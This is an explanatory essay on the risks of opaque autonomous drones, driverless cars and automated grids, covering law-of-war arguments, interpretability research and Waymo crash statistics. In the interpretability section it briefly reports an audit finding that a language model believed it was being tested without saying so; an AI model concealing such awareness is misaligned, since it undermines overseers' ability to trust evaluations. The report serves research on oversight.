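# Near-term risks of autonomous armed drones, self-driving cars and automated power grids that act on opaque logic

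## What these machines decide, and three ways their logic is opaque

Autonomous armed drones, self-driving cars and automated power grids act on sensor readings without waiting for a person to approve each step. A driverless taxi brakes, a drone steers into a truck, and a relay disconnects a transmission line. Some of these actions happen too quickly for anyone to review, and some come from software whose workings its own supervisors cannot inspect. A system is *opaque* when the people responsible for it cannot tell why it acted as it did or predict what it will do.

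Engineers, regulators and military lawyers disagree about how much opacity matters. Some hold that nobody should give physical control to a machine that people cannot explain. Others think a good measured record is enough, even without an explanation. A third group relies on limits outside the machine to contain its errors. It is hard to judge between these positions without knowing what the machines decide, and the decisions made by a self-driving taxi, an armed drone and an automated substation have little in common.

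### The loop from sensor to action

Drones, cars and grids all work in the same loop. Each one senses its surroundings, interprets the readings, predicts what will happen next, chooses an action, carries it out and starts again.

When a driverless car approaches a parked van, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sense the scene. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes software that combines the three streams of data into a set of objects, one of which might be a pedestrian half hidden by the van. Another part of the software predicts how the pedestrian and other road users will move and generates a path for the car. A separate layer checks that path, and the car slows.

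A drone with *terminal guidance* uses onboard software to steer through the last part of its flight to a target, which a person has usually chosen. For example, an operator marks a truck on the video feed. The software then stores an image of the truck and locks on, even if the truck is moving, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In each new camera frame, it finds the area that best matches the stored image, predicts the truck's movement and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the radio link, the software keeps steering without the operator. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, but does not understand the situation as an operator would.

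A voltage controller at a substation has far less to interpret. Suppose the voltage on a line that serves a neighbourhood sags to 94% of its nominal value, and the controller is set to keep it at 95% or above. The controller measures the sag and waits perhaps 30 seconds to rule out a passing dip. Each step of the transformer's adjustable winding raises the voltage by 0.625 percentage points. One step would reach only 94.625%, so the controller moves the winding two steps, which brings the voltage to 95.25%. An engineer could work out the same answer by hand from the settings sheet.

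### Written rules and fitted rules

The voltage controller is an example of *conventional automation*, which is control by rules, thresholds and equations that engineers wrote and can read. A *learned controller* is software whose decision rule is fitted to data or simulated experience. The fitting starts with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run an example through it, compare the output with the one they wanted, change all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. In reinforcement learning, a simulator supplies rewards and penalties in place of correct answers. Either way, the result is a file of numbers. Engineers can read every number, but none of them is a rule like "keep the voltage above 95%".

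Most driving software now contains learned parts, and companies disagree about how to arrange them. In the early modular designs, one program detected pedestrians, another read traffic lights, and a programmer decided what to store about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. At the other extreme, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places Tesla, Wayve and Waabi on that side. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach had been much easier to debug but that codifying human values had proved really difficult, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

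That article finds the contrast overdrawn. Companies often advertise their networks as "end-to-end", but Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that the phrase describes how a network is trained, with error signals travelling back through all of it, and not how many parts it has. Waymo trains its system this way and still keeps three large modules. Engineers know what each module is for and can test it alone. For example, if they know which objects were in a scene, they can check whether the perception module found them all. But Waymo passes both a readable list of objects and a set of learned numerical codes between its modules. The codes hold whatever else proved useful in training, so an engineer who reads the list has read only part of what the decision was based on.

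Waymo also adds a *runtime shield*, a separate check that blocks or replaces a controller's proposed action if it breaks a stated limit. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a pure single-network design risks failures that nobody can trace. The shield tests each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, but it is itself based on AI, so its checks may be opaque even though the limits are stated. Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the firm with the longest driving history.

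### What people still decide

Driverless taxis leave the most decisions to software. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a person having to watch the road, which excludes features that steer while the driver keeps watch. By August 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver. On such trips, people make only the slower decisions. The passenger picks the destination, and company staff decide whether a new version of the software is ready for release. Companies and regulators set the *operating domain*, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is approved to act. If the software later turns out to have a safety defect, the company files a *software recall*, a formal notice to a road-safety regulator, and usually fixes the defect with an update.

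Most armed drones leave far more to people. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that it takes three to six people to hit one target in Ukraine with one small drone, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software has mainly taken over the last stretch of the flight, where jamming is worst. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Militaries have a strong incentive to automate at least this much. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The software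 guiding this last stretch may be a preprogrammed routine or a more advanced system that uses AI, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can proceed without the operator. It does not cover a drone that homes in on a truck its pilot marked. A few machines do meet the definition. In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone found several objects on a range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed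 drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had set the limits of the exercise, and a pilot stood by. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. These were the first civilian deaths from such a system that Ukraine has documented, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

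How common such weapons are depends on how they are defined. CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but later in the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The statements are consistent only if the first refers to a machine that does everything, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and the second to one that does less. The Pentagon's test is less demanding than the first, because a weapon that selects its own target can qualify even if a person planned the whole route.

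A machine can also be autonomous without being opaque. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose locations nobody knew at launch, as TechRadar notes. It picks its own targets, but by a simple criterion, whether a radar is transmitting.

The degree of human involvement varies. The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point told UNN that it uses two arrangements: a person "in the loop" takes part in the critical decision, while a person "on the loop" watches the system proceed by itself and can step in. Watching helps only if the operator is ready to contradict the machine. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt, makes that less likely.

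Machines have acted faster than people on the power grid for generations, and nearly all of them are conventional. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the current passes a set value, without waiting for an operator's approval. Certified operators in control rooms make the slower decisions, such as rerouting power or cutting off some customers to save the rest. Machine learning mostly advises them. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes it as decision support that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. Learned controllers that would act directly are mainly a research subject. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, names one of them, a reinforcement-learning system for emergency control.

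### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three reasons why algorithms are opaque to people: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how a learned model works and how people reason. Lack of training matters less for cars, drones and grids, because the organisations responsible for them employ engineers. But a power grid requires another category, for systems in which somebody understands each part but nobody can foresee how the parts will behave together. Burrell's main examples, a spam filter and a program that reads handwritten digits, did not require this category.

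**A learned rule can be too complex to read.** In an invented example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). Its software brakes hard once a detector's confidence that a person stands ahead reaches 0.50. The detector scores a new image every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 1.5 metres.

| Time (seconds) | Distance to the person (metres) | Confidence | Action |
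|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.31 | continue |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 0.44 | continue |
| 0.2 | 21.0 | 0.48 | continue |
| 0.3 | 19.5 | 0.47 | continue |
| 0.4 | 18.0 | 0.53 | brake |

If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. It has only 18 metres, so it hits the person at 3 metres per second. With a threshold of 0.45, it would have started braking 21 metres away and stopped 2.25 metres short of the person.

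This log shows why the car braked when it did. Its confidence had gone from 0.47 to 0.53, passing the threshold of 0.50. An engineer chose that threshold and can defend it or lower it, though a lower one would make the car brake needlessly more often for shadows and posters. The log doesn't show why the confidence was 0.48, and not 0.60, when there was still room to stop. Perhaps the person's coat matched the wall behind, or the van hid their legs. Engineers can feed the saved image through the same network and get 0.48 again, but that doesn't explain the number. They can also paint out the coat and see whether the score rises, which gives them a clue about this image but might not hold for the next.

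The voltage controller's reading also crossed a threshold, but that reading, 94%, was a measurement that a second meter could confirm. The 0.48 is a score that the software computes, and it doesn't measure anything outside the software. It may not be a true probability either, since 700 of a thousand images with that score might contain a person, rather than 480. A single network that runs from camera to steering may have no such score to log, only the input image and the output command.

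Since nobody can read the rule, engineers have to test it to learn how it behaves, and the tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include. When the conditions in use differ from those in training or testing, the difference is called a *distribution shift*. In war, the enemy causes these shifts on purpose. CSIS found that target-recognition software in Ukraine constantly needs new battlefield data because adversaries keep finding better ways to evade it.

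Some opacity comes from **secrecy**, where somebody could explain more but chooses not to. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, so keeping their lead depends on protecting the code. The code on the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and according to The Insider it showed which categories of object the drone had been trained to attack. Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Waymo gave Understanding AI little detail on how its software represents objects, and the article's account of that step is inferred from an older research paper.

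Disclosure would end secrecy but would not reduce complexity. A regulator who received every number in the car's network would still not know why it produced 0.48. Secrecy can also make conventional automation opaque. The rule that sets the voltage at which a solar installation disconnects itself is easy to understand, but a grid operator who has never seen it cannot use it.

**Interactions among parts** can make a system opaque even when people understand each part. Suppose three parallel lines carry 240 megawatts into a city, 80 on each, and a relay disconnects any line that carries more than 100. If a tree brings one line down, the other two must carry 120 each, so their relays disconnect them as designed and the city loses power. This is a *cascade*, a chain of failures in which each disconnection or error puts stress on other parts and causes the next. It is easy to predict with three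 lines, but a network of 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs of simultaneous failures and 167 billion triples, and the outcome of each also depends on demand and generation at the time. Planners study the combinations they judge likely or dangerous and have to leave out the rest.

Drones and cars can have the same problem to the extent that they are part of larger systems. CSIS describes how Ukraine's forces, which fly around 400 types of drone, use battle-management software that combines feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. A misplaced report far from the aircraft could lead to a wrong strike even if every program involved worked as specified.

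This kind of opacity hinders prediction more than explanation. After the blackout in the example, an engineer with time-stamped relay records could reconstruct the whole sequence and explain every step. By contrast, even a complete record would not give the reason for the car's 0.48.

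## The case against giving control to machines that cannot be explained

If nobody can say why a detector gave a pedestrian a score of 0.48, perhaps nobody should have connected it to a car's brakes. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Anyone who authorises force, or control over something that can kill, must be able to foresee its effects.
2. To foresee a machine's effects, people have to understand when it will fail.
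3. An opaque machine denies them that understanding.
4. So nobody should authorise it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, defends the first two steps and, for weapons, the conclusion. Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) provide much of the support for step 3. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also defends step 3, for high-stakes decisions of every kind. She adds that accepting the conclusion means giving up less than people think, because a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.

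### What a commander has to foresee

An autonomous weapon system strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a tank. Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, the commander who activates the system does not choose the target or the moment of the strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the commander must therefore judge, before activation, whether every strike the weapon could make while active, anywhere in the area, would be lawful.

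The duty of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Tanks and warships are military by nature and will probably still be military when the weapon reaches them. Other objects are military only while they are used that way. A requisitioned civilian truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but a truck of the same shape may be carrying fleeing civilians. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a surrendering soldier whose movements in laying down a weapon may look to a sensor like those of a soldier about to shoulder one.

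Under the duty of *proportionality*, the civilian harm a commander expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both depend on where and when the weapon strikes. Hitting a tank beside a full bus would harm far more civilians than hitting the same tank on an empty road, and the commander has to judge proportionality before knowing which situation will arise. The duty of *precaution* requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to cancel its strike, the ICRC holds that the law may require a different weapon.

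Opacity makes this harder, because the commander no longer knows what might set the weapon off. The user of a radar-hunting Harpy can ask whether any civilian radar will be transmitting in the area. The user of a drone with a network trained on images of armoured vehicles would need to know which harvesters, buses or fuel lorries the network would also misclassify as armour, in rain and at dusk, and nobody can get that list by inspecting its weights. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, and likens using a weapon that people cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing".

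If a weapon is that opaque in its normal uses, the ICRC regards it as indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal. Lawyers who review the weapon before a state adopts it would have the same trouble as the commander, and they would have to repeat the review whenever machine learning changed how it selects targets. Since May 2021, the ICRC has also asked states to expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, a recommendation it repeats in *Autonomous weapons*. The US Department of Defense has also identified explainability as a key factor, as N. G. Wood notes in an article on explainable AI in war. But military lawyers are still debating the point. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which followed a US Cyber Command legal conference, lists ten questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

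Much of the ICRC's case is about autonomy, though, and would hold even if every weapon's logic could be explained. It describes landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A landmine is easy to explain, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but the person who lays it cannot foresee who that will be. The ICRC's position also leaves out most of the drones now flying in Ukraine, because its definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

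### Failures that nobody can list in advance

A user who cannot read the network could still test it on harvesters and buses, but the results may not hold in conditions that differ from the tests, a problem known as distribution shift. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues warn in a UNIDIR report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, that a system that passes in the desert may not perform equally well in snow. They add that opacity makes errors hard to diagnose. If the system fails in snow, engineers may not be able to tell whether the glare or the white background caused the failure, so they may not know what to test next.

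Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a UNIDIR report on the data that autonomous systems depend on, goes further. He told UNIDIR that all complex weapons fail, but that the failures of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If he is right, step 3 holds for any autonomous weapon that meets conditions its designers did not plan for, and such conditions are common in war.

However, UNIDIR's researchers do not go as far as step 4. Persi Paoli and colleagues want rigorous evidence before anyone authorises a system for a specific context, and records good enough for investigators to use afterwards. They also think AI could help commanders obey the law, for example by suggesting tactics that put fewer civilians at risk. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) treated the matter as one of degree and asked how much predictability and understandability each use of a weapon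 requires.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that models people can follow from the start, which she calls *interpretable*, often work as well as opaque ones. That would make it easy to refuse opaque systems. She objects to black boxes that come with an explanation attached, usually produced by a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

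An explanation can also be accurate but tell people very little. Engineers often explain image networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that the network relied on. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other with the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. A map for the car in the earlier example might highlight the pedestrian's coat, but engineers still would not know how the network had interpreted it.

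Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from structured data, which fits in a table. In New York City she worked on predicting failures in the electrical grid, using trouble tickets, manhole inspections and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by looking at what a model was doing, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Their most accurate models used only a few meaningful quantities. In criminal justice, Rudin compared a three-rule model with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The three-rule model was just as accurate, although it uses only a person's age and number of past crimes, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

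In both cases, people had already chosen meaningful columns of data, such as age or past crimes. A camera image has no such columns. The brightness of one pixel doesn't show whether a pedestrian is there, so a network has to learn which combinations of pixels matter. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy, and for complex problems she suggests models that compare new cases with past ones. A pedestrian detector of this sort might show the stored images that most resemble the new one. But if the network had learned what counts as a resemblance, that part of the process would still be opaque.

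Rudin's claim is therefore more convincing for power grids than for cars or drones. A learned controller on the grid would work from voltages, frequencies and power flows, which are already meaningful quantities. But the New York project only predicted failures, and controlling a grid in real time is a different task. Rudin wrote that she had never seen an application that needed a complete black box, but the fields she listed were healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, none of which involves steering by camera. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) restates her rule with an exception, ruling out black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they are "absolutely necessary", which they may never be. If no readable model can spot pedestrians as well as a deep network does, the exception would cover every driverless car that depends on such a network.

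### People are opaque too

Nobody can explain a taxi driver's decisions by reading his neurons either. A driver who brakes late may not know why, and the reasons a soldier gives for firing may be ones he came up with afterwards. States license drivers and arm soldiers anyway, so it can seem unfair to ask more of a machine.

One reply is that people can answer for what they do. A court can question a driver, check the answers against other evidence and punish the driver if the two conflict. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that, after a serious accident, it would be unacceptable to tell a judge that nobody understood why a self-driving car did what it did. For autonomous weapons, *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British campaign group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement that would prohibit some kinds of system and make it easier to judge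 how people used the rest. Holland Michel, in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, doubts that saying humans should always be accountable is enough if the weapons have unknown failure points.

A court can make a company pay for a crash without knowing why the software failed, just as many countries make a dog's owner pay for a bite regardless of why the dog bit. Criminal blame is harder to assign, because a commander who could not have known that a drone would attack a bus has not obviously committed a crime by failing to prevent it. On the International Committee of the Red Cross's reading, though, the commander had already broken the law by activating a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee.

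A better reply is that people make different mistakes, while copies of the same software tend to make the same one. Suppose a new kind of roadworks sign goes up overnight and 1,000 vehicles meet it in the morning. If each human driver independently has a 1% chance of misreading it, about ten of them will. If all 1,000 vehicles instead run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that this software misreads the sign, there is a 99% chance that every vehicle gets it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong. The average is ten mistakes either way, so a safety record that reports only averages would not show the difference. The stakes are higher for weapons. The ICRC warns that if an army used swarms of anti-personnel weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury, they might leave no survivors.

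When every car in a fleet runs the same software, one update can correct them all. A mistake in ordinary code would also spread across the fleet just as widely as one in a learned rule. But engineers can catch some mistakes in ordinary code by reading it before release, while a mistake in a learned rule may stay hidden until someone puts up a road sign that triggers it.

### Predictable without an explanation

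Step 2 faces a more serious objection. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people relied on steam engines long before anyone understood the underlying mechanics. Similarly, a company whose taxis have covered the same streets many times might predict their crash rate quite well without being able to explain a single braking decision.

When a swarm's behaviour emerges from the interactions of its members, users can predict it only as a set of probabilities, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. But commanders have always worked with probabilities. Artillery shells scatter around the aiming point, and nobody thinks that this alone makes artillery illegal. Gunners can rely on the scatter because tomorrow's shells will spread in much the same way as today's. A learned system is that predictable only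 while conditions stay close to those of its tests. A taxi company can do a lot to keep them close by restricting the operating domain, but an army cannot, because the enemy is trying to change them. The comparison with artillery is therefore a better argument for self-driving taxis than for armed drones.

The argument also depends on what kind of understanding step 2 requires. The ICRC wants users to know how a weapon's sensors work, what its target profile is, and how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect it. A user could learn much of this from tests, without knowing why the network gives any particular score. If step 2 requires only that people know the conditions in which a machine fails, it is hard to dispute, but then the argument no longer rules out every learned controller. The ICRC seems to want something stricter, because its proposed ban covers weapons whose effects people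 cannot sufficiently understand, predict *and* explain. On a literal reading, that would include a weapon that was perfectly predictable but unexplained.

### How far researchers can explain large networks

If researchers could read large networks, step 3 would fail and much of this dispute would go away. They have made progress, mostly on language models, but are a long way from a full account. They first hoped to match each artificial neuron to one concept, but soon gave up. In 2023 they began to find concepts in combinations of neurons instead. The results were also disappointing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

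Two of the leading groups have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to aim to fully understand how networks work, which has proved difficult. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write.

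Translating a network's internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Rudin's objection to using a second model to explain the first still partly applies, because the training did not directly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

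In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important update but does not think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. Even if every neuron in a car's network had a known job, engineers would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce 0.48, and what they would produce for a pedestrian in a different coat. For now, requiring a full explanation would mean keeping large networks out of cars and weapons.

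## The case for judging machines by their measured record

Keeping large neural networks out of cars and weapons could also lead to more deaths, if the networks would harm fewer people than the drivers and soldiers they replace. Some people would therefore use a machine whose measured record shows that it does less harm, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

### Results without reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. London argued that where people know little about causes, as in much of medicine, being able to verify a method's accuracy matters more than being able to explain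 it. A hospital that chooses a readable program over a more accurate opaque one will misdiagnose more patients. But London wanted regulators to restrict each program to the tasks it had been tested on.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued along similar lines for weapons, for example in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until a target is certain, and it has no anger to take out on civilians. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat them with dignity and respect. He expected robots to behave better than people in war, though not perfectly, and he supported a moratorium until they could. His argument was a forecast, because no such robot existed to measure.

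In a safety update, Waymo estimated that its fleet of driverless cars prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

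### Waymo's crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
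| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,020 the benchmark predicts. The biggest reduction was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of the predicted 404. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%.

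If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval around 183 crashes runs from about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction in injury crashes between 79% and 85%. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on only three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. The interval around three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. These calculations treat the human crash rate as exact, which adds little error because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

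Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. The benchmark counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven few miles. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. None of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo can't match the time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

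Crashes involving human drivers are also reported less fully than Waymo's. Waymo has had to report even very minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, though the estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without any correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

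Waymo does this analysis itself, but it publishes the mileage and crash lists so that others can repeat it. Its researchers have also used the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles.

### Independent counts and their critics

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every driverless-car crash that companies had reported from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side, rather than adjusting the human figures. In about 50 million driverless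 miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that passed or might pass this test. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, one of its largest reductions. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer, based on only about five Waymo crashes, and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The analyses differ mainly in their benchmarks for human drivers, which are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for IIHS. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since the IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy districts where its taxis work. Waymo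 does better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but its margin in any one city depends heavily on which areas analysts include and how they weight them.

Empty cars also make the injury figures for driverless cars look better. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but about half the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all companies that report to NHTSA. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are also 82% lower. This is good evidence, at least against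 the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the benefit.

Another problem is that the companies write the crash accounts. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. The contact data showed 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of these from the written accounts. Any study that relies on such accounts could miss crashes in the same way, including the IIHS one and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), which reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Still, Jang's contact data support the same general picture, since in the more serious rear-end crashes automated cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times that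 another vehicle hit them.

Other critics object to the human drivers with whom Waymo compares its cars. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suspect that much of the advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Insurance data make that unlikely. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than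 for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

But the crash rates per mile are all for one company. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Another driving system could be far worse. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan instead of waiting for crashes on public roads. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average.

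### Why deaths take so many miles to count

Injury crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. Suppose a fleet kills someone at a true rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean miles, statisticians look for the rate at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time:

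e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If self-driving cars travel 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on their death rate is three per 100 million miles, nearly triple the American average.

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) found that estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo ranged from 5 billion to 30 billion miles, depending on how much safer than human drivers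 the cars had to be. It criticized all three for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

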